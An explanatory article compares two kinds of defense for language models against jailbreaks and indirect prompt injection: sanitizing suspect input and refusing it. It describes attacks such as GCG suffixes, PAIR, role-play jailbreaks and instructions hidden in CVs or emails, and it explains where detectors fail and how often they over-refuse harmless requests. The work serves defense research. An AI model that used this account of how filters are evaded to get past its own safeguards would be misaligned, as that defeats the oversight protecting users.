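# Sanitizing suspicious inputs or refusing them: how two defenses for language models compare

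## What is the difference between sanitizing an input and refusing it?

A large language model takes in text and produces text in reply. Companies use such models to build chatbots, search tools and email assistants. Because a model's behavior depends on the text it receives, a person who controls some of that text can try to steer the model, for example to get an answer the developers meant to block or to hijack a task someone else has set.

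Many systems check incoming text for signs of an attack, but they differ in what they do next. A system can *sanitize* the input by changing it so that an attack in it loses its effect, then process what remains. It can *refuse* the whole request because it classifies the request as an attack. It can also reject less by *withholding* one flagged document and carrying on with the rest of the task. Which of these works best depends largely on who the attacker is.

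### Tokens, embeddings and trained refusal

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) give the example of "studying", which can enter a model as one token or as two, "study" and "ing". The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents the token in all further computation. A defender can change the text by deleting or replacing tokens, or can keep every token and change the embeddings to alter how much each one influences the model.

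Developers also train models to decline certain requests. If someone asks for help with counterfeiting money, a well-trained model apologizes and perhaps gives a reason. A guard model, by contrast, is a separate classifier that judges whether an input or output is harmful or an attack, so that the surrounding software can stop the request. The user may see the same apology either way, but the trained refusal and the guard model can fail independently.

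### Who the attacker is

A jailbreak is a user's prompt designed to make a model give help that its developers trained it to refuse. Suppose developers train a homework assistant not to write whole essays. A pupil might still get one by asking the assistant to play a teacher in a story who reads a finished essay aloud. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists this kind of role-play among the common techniques, along with unusual encodings and character strings found by automated search. NIST classifies jailbreaks as direct attacks because the attacker is the system's primary user.

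In an indirect prompt injection, a third-party attacker hides instructions in data that a model reads for an innocent user. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They observed that once a model retrieves web pages or emails, data and instructions become harder to tell apart, because both reach the model as text. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employer who asks a model to summarize a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses. The candidate's CV contains a line, perhaps in white type on a white background, ordering the model to call this candidate the best fit.

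Even if a sanitizer works perfectly, the best result of cleaning a jailbreak is a refusal, while cleaning an injection lets the model finish the task. Removing the story from the pupil's prompt leaves a plain request for a finished essay, which the model must still refuse by itself. Removing the planted line from the CV leaves a CV and an employer's honest question, which the model can answer.

Jain and colleagues found that how well sanitizing stops a jailbreak depends on the model that receives the cleaned prompt. They attached machine-generated strings to harmful requests and had another model paraphrase each prompt. On Vicuna-7B, paraphrasing cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for the requests with no attack string. On Guanaco-7B, the rate fell from 96% to 33%, compared with 31% with no string. Alpaca-7B complied with 95% of the harmful requests even without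 a string, so paraphrasing had almost no trained refusal to restore, and the success rate fell only from 96% to 88%. That drop came from the paraphrasing model, which sometimes declined to rewrite a harmful prompt.

An attack can appear in a user's message even when the user is not the attacker. Greshake and colleagues describe a website that inserts an injection into text that a visitor copies and then pastes into ChatGPT. Terminology adds to the confusion, since Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, follow a common convention and count jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection.

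### One suspicious email, four responses

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize ten new emails and list anything that needs doing. One email, from a caterer, gives the delivery time for Friday's lunch and asks the user to confirm the number of guests by Wednesday. It also contains a sentence telling any AI assistant to praise the caterer to its user. A detector flags the email.

The bluntest response is to refuse the whole task. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a defense of this type in a simulated office, bank, chat service and travel agency, where an agent (a model that calls software tools to carry out a task) handles emails, payments and bookings. A classifier checked everything the tools returned and aborted the agent if it detected an injection anywhere. With this defense, the caterer's sentence would prevent the user from getting a summary of any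 of the ten emails. An attacker who merely wants to disrupt the service could do so with a single sentence that sets off the detector.

Withholding limits the loss to a single email, so the user gets nine summaries and misses the news about lunch. Pydantic, which publishes a software library for building agents, offers a component that can do this. It classifies each tool result and, if a developer turns on blocking, replaces the high-risk ones with a short message.

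A more precise defense, called hard removal, deletes the planted sentence and keeps the rest of the email. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to long documents, cutting out suspect tokens before the main model sees the text. But the caterer's line about guest numbers is also an instruction, and a legitimate one. Wang and colleagues met the same problem in an AgentDojo email titled "TODOs for the week", where a rule against all commands would delete most of the content. Their sanitizer therefore reads the user's request as well as the data, so that it can tell which instructions belong to the task. If a sanitizer wrongly deletes the Wednesday deadline, the user may never find out, because the summary still looks complete.

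Finally, the system can keep the suspect tokens and weaken them. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Token Highlighter*, call this soft removal. If $q_i$ is a token and $\mathcal{Q}$ the set of suspect tokens, the model receives

$$x'_i = \begin{cases} \beta \cdot \mathrm{embed}(q_i) & \text{if } q_i \in \mathcal{Q} \\ \mathrm{embed}(q_i) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where β is a number between 0 and 1. At β = 1 nothing changes, and Hu and colleagues treat β = 0 as equivalent to hard removal. They designed the method for jailbreaks, after earlier work had found that deleting tokens outright does considerable damage to ordinary queries. Applied to the caterer's email, the same operation would leave the planted sentence in place with less influence on the summary.

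These responses differ in how much text they act on, from a few tokens to the entire request, and in how strongly they act on it. Paraphrasing and smoothing act on the whole prompt, but mildly, because they try to keep its meaning. Smoothing runs the model on several altered copies of an input and combines the answers. Acting on only a few tokens requires more information. A system can refuse an input after judging only whether the input as a whole is suspicious, but it has to locate the offending tokens before it can delete or weaken them. Several methods locate them by attribution, which means scoring parts of an input by how much they cause a given output.

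### The trouble with the word "filter"

Researchers and software makers use "filter" for nearly all of these actions. The "perplexity filter" of Jain and colleagues measures how improbable a text is according to a language model and rejects the prompt if it is too improbable. *PISmith* (2026) uses "filter-based" for detectors that judge whether a text contains an injection. DataFilter, by Wang and colleagues, instead removes the injection and passes on the rest of the text. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), a "filter" that flags a prompt may reject it, ask the user for clarification or sanitize part of it.

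The word "filter" is also used for defenses that neither change nor reject an input. The "tool filter" in AgentDojo restricts which tools an agent may call before it reads any untrusted data. "Output filtering" in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the model's response with a list of known secrets before the user sees it. In Mastra's *PromptInjectionDetector*, a component for developers of agents, "filter" is one of four settings and removes the flagged message. The other three reject the input with an error, log a warning and let the message through, or rewrite the message.

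*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) uses "sanitization" broadly enough to include methods such as SecAlign, which retrain the model to resist injections. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) makes a more useful distinction between discarding an entire prompt and neutralizing the injection while keeping the safe data. Comparing two results requires knowing what each system does when its detector flags an input, because the same detector making the same errors can remove one sentence or block the whole task.

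### How researchers score a defense

The usual measure of security is the attack success rate, or ASR. Its name suggests the share of attacks that succeed, but researchers compute it in at least two ways. Suppose that an attacker has a set $D$ of goals and makes $N$ attempts at each, and let $I(Q_{d,n})$ equal 1 if attempt $n$ at goal $d$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Luo and Han give both versions:

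$$\mathrm{ASR}_{avg} = \frac{\sum_n \sum_d I(Q_{d,n})}{|D| \cdot N} \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{@N} = \frac{\sum_d \max_n I(Q_{d,n})}{|D|}$$

The average version is the success rate per attempt. The @N version counts a goal as met if any of the N attempts works, so it can only rise as the attacker keeps trying.

An attack's success rate over many attempts can be much higher than its rate on a single attempt. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give the example of a prompt that succeeds 1% of the time. Over 392 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The number 392 comes from a published comparison that reported 89% success for a new jailbreak and 31% for an older one, but gave the new one 392 attempts per goal and the older one a single attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 published test prompts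 to the model Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a setting that makes its answers highly random, and got at least one success on 83% of them.

Errors in judging success distort the figures further. In another of their examples, two systems both have a true ASR of 50%, and the automated judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge errs in different directions on the two, the reported rates are 60% and 46%.

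A defense against injections should keep the system useful as well as lower the ASR, and AgentDojo measures usefulness in two ways. Clean utility, which AgentDojo calls benign utility, is how well the defended system does legitimate tasks when no attack is present. AgentDojo has 97 such tasks. Utility under attack is how often the user's own task still succeeds when an injection is present. AgentDojo measures it over 629 cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal, and counts a success only if the attack also causes no side effects. Utility under attack has no real counterpart for jailbreaks, because the attacker's request is the task. Studies of jailbreak defenses instead assess the quality of answers to ordinary questions.

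A false positive is a harmless input, document or token that a defense treats as an attack. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, especially those that resemble harmful ones, and Luo and Han cite two sets of test questions that measure it, XSTest and OR-Bench. A false positive leads to a refusal only if the system refuses whatever it flags. In an agent, small error rates add up over many tool calls. Some AgentDojo tasks need as many as 18. If a detector wrongly flagged 2% of harmless tool results, each independently, about 30% of 18-call tasks would contain at least one false alarm, and a system that aborts on any flag would fail all of those tasks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) advises developers to measure false positives on their agent's own tool outputs, because error rates on ordinary prose do not predict them, and to work out how many tasks they would block.

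Two recent experiments show that attack success rate (ASR) can be misleading by itself. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a fixed set of injections succeeded less than 10% of the time against the undefended model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Adding a detector called PIGuard reduced that rate to zero but also cut clean utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. *CT0* (2026), which presents a model for cybersecurity work, tests a guard made of fixed text patterns. The guard stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent finished only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without the guard. A model-based guard in the same test stopped most of the fixed attacks with little loss of utility, cutting successful attacks from 16 to 2 while the number of clean tasks completed fell only from 23 to 22 of 32.

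### Older versions of the choice

Web programmers have long faced a similar decision. In an SQL injection, an attacker enters text in a web form, and the database runs it as part of a command. A site can reject such input or escape it, which means encoding the characters so that the database treats them as plain text. Rejecting every apostrophe would shut out a customer named O'Brien, while escaping lets the name through. Geng and colleagues were inspired by this practice but note that natural language has no clear boundary between instruction and data, so a sanitizer has to work out what a passage means. Image recognition researchers faced the same choice with pictures altered slightly to fool a classifier. Some tried to detect the altered pictures and others to purify them, but Jain and colleagues recount that attackers who knew the defense overcame many methods of both kinds. Jain and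 colleagues then tested paraphrasing as the textual counterpart of purifying an image.

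## How does rewriting a whole prompt disarm an attack?

A defender who suspects an attack but cannot locate it can rewrite the entire prompt. This works best against attacks that depend on exact wording. The standard example is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an automated jailbreak from 2023. It adds a suffix of tokens to a harmful request, then repeatedly swaps tokens in the suffix to make the model more likely to start its answer by agreeing. The suffix usually looks like gibberish. Because its effect depends on those particular tokens, a rewrite that keeps only the meaning of the prompt tends to break it.

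### Paraphrasing

Jain and colleagues tested paraphrasing against 20-token GCG suffixes that they had optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt before passing it to the target model. The paraphrase usually restated the harmful request without the suffix, so the target received something close to the plain request. The defense therefore helps mainly when the target already refuses such requests. Paraphrasing cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 5% on Vicuna, which refuses most plain harmful requests, but left it at 88% on Alpaca, which complies with nearly all of them.

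A small test in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) fits this pattern. Two models paraphrased their input before answering it. Each received 20 jailbreak prompts, half relying on encodings or altered spelling and half on role-play. The attack success rate fell from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B. The increase on Mistral is only two prompts, too few to show that paraphrasing made it less safe. But in a separate part of the study, Mistral gave at least some harmful content for 46% of direct requests, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for none.

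The 45% figure for Llama is probably too high. The program that scored these answers looked for stock refusal phrases and missed those written with curly apostrophes. In the study's main test, at least 49 of the 102 Llama-3.1-8B answers that it scored as successful attacks were refusals.

Paraphrasing requires one extra model call and lowers answer quality somewhat. Jain and colleagues measured quality with AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to ordinary instructions with reference answers. Scores fell by about 10% on Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% on Guanaco. Some of the loss came from mistakes in the paraphrasing. GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of rephrasing it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information.

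Because of these losses, Jain and colleagues recommend paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector flags. A false positive then leads to a somewhat worse answer instead of no answer. That matters for a detector like their perplexity filter, which flagged almost one in ten ordinary prompts.

### Splitting words differently

A defender can also disturb an attack by changing how the tokenizer divides the text, without changing the text itself. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from small pieces such as single characters and joins neighboring pieces according to a learned list of merges. The last merge for "studying" may join "study" and "ing". BPE-dropout skips some merges at random, and if it skips that one, the model receives the word as two tokens.

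Jain and colleagues expected ordinary text to survive this treatment because training data contains many misspelled and broken-up words. But a GCG suffix may need its exact sequence of tokens. Skipping 40% of merges worked best on Vicuna and Guanaco. ASR fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, a much weaker effect than paraphrasing had. On Falcon, which already complied with most plain harmful requests, ASR rose from 70% to 78%.

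The same treatment made Vicuna slightly worse at refusing harmful requests that had no suffix. It complied with 11% of them, up from 6%, while Guanaco complied with 33%, up from 31%. Jain and colleagues suggest that the models learned to refuse normally tokenized requests, so they refuse less reliably when the tokens look unusual. Developers might fix this by including randomly split text in training.

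Retokenization needs no extra model call, but it splits prompts into more tokens, which take up more of the context window. It also lowered Vicuna's AlpacaEval win rate from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%.

### Voting over altered copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, started from the observation that GCG suffixes are fragile. The attack worked 98% of the time on Vicuna, but changing a tenth of the characters in the suffix could bring that below 1%. A defender does not know where the suffix is, however, and random edits to the whole prompt may miss it. SmoothLLM therefore makes several attempts and takes a vote:

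1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. Change q% of the characters in each copy at random. With q = 10, "Summarize this article" might become "Sumzarize this art%cle".
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Use a separate judge, such as another language model, to label each answer as jailbroken or safe.
5. Take the majority label and return a random answer that has it.

The example in step 2 shows a "swap" edit, which replaces scattered characters. SmoothLLM can also insert new characters or overwrite one continuous stretch, called a patch.

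SmoothLLM uses the judge's labels only to determine which group of answers is larger. If most of the copies produce harmful answers, SmoothLLM returns one of them, even though the judge has labeled it as jailbroken. Like paraphrasing, SmoothLLM therefore depends on the model refusing the altered prompt.

With swap edits and more than six copies, SmoothLLM brought the ASR of GCG below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. It was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the harmful request until it finds a persuasive version. PAIR's ASR fell by half on Vicuna and GPT-4, but by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. PAIR prompts are readable English, which a person or a model can usually still follow when a few letters are wrong.

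Heavier editing sometimes appeared to make the defense worse. At 20% edits, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols, and some judges count such a reply as a jailbreak.

### What the SmoothLLM certificate guarantees

Robey and colleagues also worked out how likely the vote is to succeed, given an assumption about the attack. Write the prompt as $[G;S]$, where $G$ is the harmful request and $S$ is the suffix. Let $\mathrm{JB}$ equal 1 if an answer is jailbroken and 0 if it is safe. The suffix is *k-unstable* if, for every string $S'$ of the same length,

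$$\mathrm{JB}(\mathrm{LLM}([G;S'])) = 0 \iff d_H(S,S') \ge k$$

Here $d_H$ is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. So the attack fails exactly when at least k characters of the suffix have changed.

Now let α be the chance that one altered copy gives a safe answer. The chance that SmoothLLM as a whole returns a safe answer, which Robey and colleagues call the defense success probability (DSP), is

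$$\mathrm{DSP} = \Pr[X \ge N/2], \qquad \Pr[X = x] = \binom{N}{x}\,\alpha^{x} (1-\alpha)^{N-x}$$

Here $X$ is the number of copies that give a safe answer. It behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. A tie counts as safe.

With swap edits, α depends on $Y$, the number of edits that happen to land in the suffix. If the prompt has $m$ characters, the suffix has $m_S$ and each copy receives $M$ edits, then

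$$\alpha \approx \Pr[Y \ge k], \qquad \Pr[Y = y] = \frac{\binom{m_S}{y}\binom{m-m_S}{M-y}}{\binom{m}{M}}$$

The exact formula also allows for a random replacement that happens to match the original character. (The first coefficient in *SmoothLLM* has $M$ where the standard formula has $m_S$.)

In an unrealistically short prompt of 20 characters, where the last 10 are the suffix, there are 190 ways to choose two characters to change in each copy: 45 miss the suffix entirely, 45 change two of its characters, and 100 change one. If one changed suffix character is enough to break the attack (k = 1), 145 of the 190 choices work, so α is about 76% and a vote over five copies succeeds 91% of the time. If breaking the attack takes two changed characters (k = 2), only 45 choices work, so α drops to 24% and the vote succeeds 9% of the time.

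Voting over more copies thus helps when a single copy is more likely than not to break the attack, and hurts otherwise. Even two copies (N = 2) do well because, under the tie rule, the attack must succeed on both. In the experiments, two copies with 10% swap edits cut GCG's ASR from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2.

Real suffixes do not have a sharp breaking point. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, changed growing numbers of characters in attack suffixes and found that ASR declines gradually. For GCG on Llama 2 with swap edits, they fitted the curve

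$$\mathrm{ASR}(k) \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

which levels off at 1.3% and never reaches zero. They therefore proposed a looser condition. A suffix is *(k, ε)-unstable* if an altered copy still jailbreaks the model with probability at most ε once at least k characters of the suffix have changed.

In the worked example, a company accepts ε = 0.05, and the curve falls below that 5% at k = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 24 edits per copy, ten copies are then enough to certify a 95% chance of a safe answer.

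The looser certificate has its own gap because the fitted curve is an average over many suffixes, while SmoothLLM votes on copies of a single one. If 5% of suffixes kept working after almost any edit and the rest failed after any edit, the average would still be 5%, but extra copies would not help against the suffixes that kept working. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt the suffix to the defense.

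### What SmoothLLM costs

SmoothLLM runs the model N times for every prompt, usually with N no higher than 20. Robey and colleagues point out that the attacker needs far more queries, since GCG by default uses about 256,000 to produce one suffix. But the attacker runs those queries only when making a suffix, while a company that applies SmoothLLM to all traffic must run the model N times for every harmless question as well.

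The edits also damage harmless questions. Robey and colleagues found that Vicuna's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 77.4% to 71.9% with 5% edits and 20 copies. As the table below shows, losses were much larger in later measurements at 10%, a rate that stops attacks better.

Robey and colleagues tried to avoid this loss with a variant that uses the copies only for the vote. If the vote comes out safe, the model answers the original, unedited prompt. The variant matched the undefended model on a test of instruction following, and they report similar protection against GCG and PAIR. They do not clearly explain why the protection remains. A fragile suffix fails on the edited copies, so the vote comes out safe, but the suffix still works on the original prompt, which the model then answers.

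### Rewriting the copies by meaning

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, kept the vote but replaced the random typos with rewrites that preserve meaning. The model itself produces each rewrite by correcting the spelling, putting the verbs in the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating the prompt into French, summarizing it, paraphrasing it, or reformatting it with headings and lists.

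The best rewrite depends on the prompt. Correcting the spelling changes much of a GCG suffix but almost nothing in a PAIR prompt that hides a criminal request in a well-written story. A summary may drop the story. On Vicuna, PAIR had an ASR of 57% against voting over spell-checked copies and 27% against voting over summaries. But summaries also lose details that honest users need, so Ji and colleagues trained a small network to pick suitable rewrites for each prompt. They rewarded the network when the model refused an attack or answered an ordinary question correctly.

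They compared the result with earlier defenses on Vicuna-13B, using attacks prepared against the undefended model. Each defense in the table used ten copies, except for the single paraphrase. The times are for one graphics processor (GPU).

| Defense | GCG ASR | PAIR ASR | AlpacaEval win rate | PIQA accuracy | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 93.7% | 86.9% | 68.4% | 0.7 |
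| Single paraphrase | 22.7% | 42.0% | 72.2% | 34.8% | 1.7 |
| SmoothLLM, 10% swap edits | 2.7% | 50.0% | 58.7% | 25.6% | 7.8 |
| Semantic Smoothing, summaries only | 5.3% | 26.7% | 63.1% | 58.4% | 43.8 |
| Semantic Smoothing, trained choice | 4.0% | 22.0% | 84.4% | 67.4% | 51.4 |

The trained version kept nearly all of the model's usefulness and stopped more PAIR attacks than SmoothLLM did. Most of that advantage came from the training, since choosing rewrites at random left PAIR's success rate at 47%. The training data included other GCG and PAIR prompts, so the results for those two attacks may overstate how well the defense works. But the success rate of PromptRS, a random-search attack absent from the training data, still fell from 95% to 29%.

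Rewriting the prompt slows the response. Ten copies require ten calls to rewrite the prompt and ten more to answer the rewritten versions, plus any calls to the judge. Running the copies in parallel on four GPUs cut the time from 51 seconds to 3.4.

Ji and colleagues also had Vicuna paraphrase 100 prompts with GCG suffixes, and the suffix disappeared in only 17 of them. In the other 83, the paraphrase turned the gibberish into a readable instruction, such as to play a role or to answer in a particular format. To test whether these instructions reflected the original prompts, they showed people a model's answer to one GCG prompt alongside two paraphrased prompts, and asked which of the two had led to the answer. People chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So a paraphrase can preserve part of the attack in plain English, and the model then has to refuse a role-play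 request instead of gibberish.

### Adding noise to the embeddings

Typos are a crude way to disturb a prompt, because one wrong letter can turn a word into several unfamiliar tokens. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, leave the text alone and add random noise to the embeddings of the user's message. In one version, each embedding $e$ becomes

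$$e' = e + z \cdot \frac{e}{\lVert e \rVert}$$

where $z$ is a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. This changes the length of the embedding but keeps it on the same line, since much of a token's meaning may lie in its direction. Soft removal, described in the previous section, also changes the length of embeddings, but it shrinks only the suspect tokens.

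RESTA, a method from Hase and colleagues, makes ten noisy copies of the prompt. The model predicts the next token of the answer from each copy, the predictions are put to a vote, and all ten copies continue from the winning token. After 20 tokens the voting stops, and the model finishes the answer from the original prompt without noise. The method relies on the tendency of models to continue an answer as they began it. An answer that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse, and GCG works by forcing the model to open with agreement instead.

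This makes RESTA take less computation than voting on complete answers. For a 150-token answer, the model generates 200 tokens during the vote and 130 afterwards, a total of 330, compared with 1,500 for ten full answers. RESTA also works without a judge. However, it requires access to the model's embeddings, so a company that reaches a model only through a text interface can use SmoothLLM but not RESTA.

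On Vicuna-13B, RESTA with σ = 0.8 cut GCG's ASR from 94% to 9%, while the AlpacaEval score fell only from 61.5% to 57.7%. SmoothLLM reached a similar ASR of 7% but lowered the score to 27.8%. RESTA did worse on instructions that a program can check, such as a required word count, where accuracy fell from 47% to 31%. PAIR was again harder to stop. Light noise reduced its ASR from 84% to 50% with almost no drop in the AlpacaEval score, and heavier noise reduced it to 30% but lowered the score to 50%.

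### Results on newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2023, which were easy to jailbreak. Newer models refuse more attacks on their own, so rewriting the prompt adds less protection and can do net harm. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *SoK* that a defense should be judged by how much security it adds to the model's own refusals. In their tests on Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, the benefit depended heavily on the model and the attack, and a defense could make the model much slower, much less useful and much more likely to refuse harmless requests.

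Paraphrasing does not always lead to more refusals. In *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026), agents facing injected instructions failed some tasks after paraphrasing, but never because they refused. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested jailbreaks written in fluent English, which have no fragile suffix to break. The average attack success rate was 15% with SmoothLLM and 16% with Semantic Smoothing, compared with 13% for the undefended models.

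## How does a system decide to refuse a whole input?

A system refuses an input when a detector's score for it exceeds a threshold. With a lower threshold, the system catches more attacks but also refuses more harmless inputs. Detectors score different things, such as how odd the wording is or whether a document can distract a model from a simple task.

### Scoring how odd the wording is

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into a measure of how unexpected the whole text is. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens,

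$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

If the model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. GCG suffixes have a far higher perplexity than ordinary prose. According to Pratap and colleagues, Alon and Kamfonas found that nearly 90% of GCG strings have a perplexity above 1,000.

Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests with no jailbreak attached. Their filter therefore passes all of these requests and leaves the model to refuse them.

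A long stretch of normal prose can hide a short string of gibberish. If 90 tokens of prose have a perplexity of 20 and the ten tokens of gibberish after them have a perplexity of 8,000, the whole prompt scores only about 36, because the formula averages logarithms. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a windowed version, which splits the prompt into chunks of ten tokens and flags the whole prompt if any chunk scores too high. In this example, a chunk containing only the gibberish would still score 8,000.

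In 2023 tests across five models, the windowed perplexity filter caught every GCG attack, and the basic filter missed 1% on one model. But the basic filter also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary AlpacaEval instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2% to 16%, depending on which model computed the perplexity.

A perplexity filter misses fluent jailbreaks because perplexity measures how unusual the wording is, and a harmful request can use normal wording. A role-play prompt in good English is about as predictable as a short story. Pratap and colleagues ran a perplexity filter on fluent jailbreaks and got no detections in 3,000 test records. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, tested a filter against nine kinds of attack. It let through every prompt from eight of them and 62%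 of the prompts from the ninth, GCG. Wang, Ji and colleagues set the threshold in the same way as Jain and colleagues, but used different harmful requests and a different model to compute perplexity, so a detection rate from one setup may not hold in another.

### Deleting text to test what remains

A safety filter can instead classify requests as harmful or harmless. But an attacker can fool the filter with a suffix, much as GCG fools the main model. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) adapted GCG to attack a small trained classifier and found that 12 added tokens were enough to reduce its detection rate to zero.

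Erase-and-check deletes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time and runs the filter on what remains each time. For example, a pupil asks the homework assistant for a whole essay, which it must not write, and adds three junk tokens (J1, J2 and J3) that fool the filter.

| Tokens deleted | Text that the filter checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Write my whole history essay J1 J2 J3 | Passes |
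| 1 | Write my whole history essay J1 J2 | Passes |
| 2 | Write my whole history essay J1 | Passes |
| 3 | Write my whole history essay | Flagged |

The system refuses the prompt as soon as the filter flags any version of it. If the filter flags none, the model receives the original prompt. Erase-and-check deletes text only to decide whether to refuse, while hard removal passes the shortened text to the model.

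Kumar and colleagues proved a guarantee for this procedure. Let $P$ be a harmful prompt drawn from a collection $\mathcal{H}$, let $\alpha$ be the attacker's suffix, and let $d$ be the largest number of tokens that the procedure deletes. Write $\mathrm{EC} = 1$ if erase-and-check refuses and $h = 1$ if the filter alone flags a text. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{H}}[\mathrm{EC}(P + \alpha)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{H}}[h(P)] \qquad \text{for all } |\alpha| \le d$$

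Erase-and-check catches at least as many harmful prompts with a suffix as the filter catches without one. If the suffix has at most $d$ tokens, one of the deletions removes exactly the suffix, and the filter then checks the plain request. A developer can therefore find the guaranteed detection rate just by running the filter on plain harmful requests, without any attacks. Llama 2, acting as the filter, flagged 92% of 520 AdvBench requests. A trained classifier based on DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, flagged all 120 harmful requests in its test set.

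The guarantee does not cover a suffix longer than $d$ or a jailbreak whose story runs through the entire prompt, because in either case no deletion leaves only the plain request. When Pratap and colleagues tested fluent jailbreaks, deleting more tokens did not change the attack success rate.

Checking many remainders also raises false positives, since a single wrong flag is enough for a refusal. With $d = 20$, the filter checks 21 texts for each prompt. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless texts, each independently, the system would refuse 10% of harmless prompts. In practice the 21 texts are so alike that the errors often occur together, and Kumar and colleagues measured false positive rates of about 3% with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT. But deletion can make a harmless question look worse, as when "How do I kill weeds" loses its last word and becomes "How do I kill". Kumar and colleagues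 included shortened safe prompts, labeled as safe, in DistilBERT's training data, which probably explains its lower false positive rate.

Attackers can also insert tokens in the middle of a prompt. The procedure then has to try deleting every continuous stretch of text up to a set length. For a 100-token prompt and stretches of up to 20 tokens, that means 1,810 deletions. Llama 2's accuracy on safe prompts fell faster in this setting, and Kumar and colleagues stopped at stretches of 12 tokens. If the attacker can scatter tokens anywhere, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inserted tokens the procedure allows for. With six scattered tokens, the DistilBERT version took 28 seconds per prompt.

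A faster variant, GreedyEC, repeatedly deletes whichever token's removal most increases the filter's harmfulness score. With nine rounds, it caught over 94% of GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens and flagged less than 4% of safe prompts, but it does not guarantee detection.

### Guard models trained on a written policy

Catching a fluent jailbreak requires a classifier that can recognize a forbidden request in many forms. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained such classifiers. Anthropic began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to block and what to allow. The version for chemical weapons blocks help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals but allows explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications. Without the list of what to allow, a classifier might learn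 to flag chemistry in general.

A model that had not been trained to refuse then wrote questions and answers for each category. Sharma and colleagues multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and had a model invent further attacks. They also added many harmless queries. Developers can cover a new danger by editing the constitution and generating new training data.

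The system has two classifiers. One reads the prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. At every token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer mid-sentence. Sharma and colleagues measured what each part adds, using prompts from people whom Anthropic invited to attack the system. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model with no safety training and 14% for one with trained refusal. Adding the prompt classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

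Reading the model's answer can also prevent false positives. Wang, Ji and colleagues tested the guard model WildGuard on OR-Bench, whose questions are harmless but look suspicious. WildGuard flagged over 10% of them when it read only the question and under 5% when it also read the answer.

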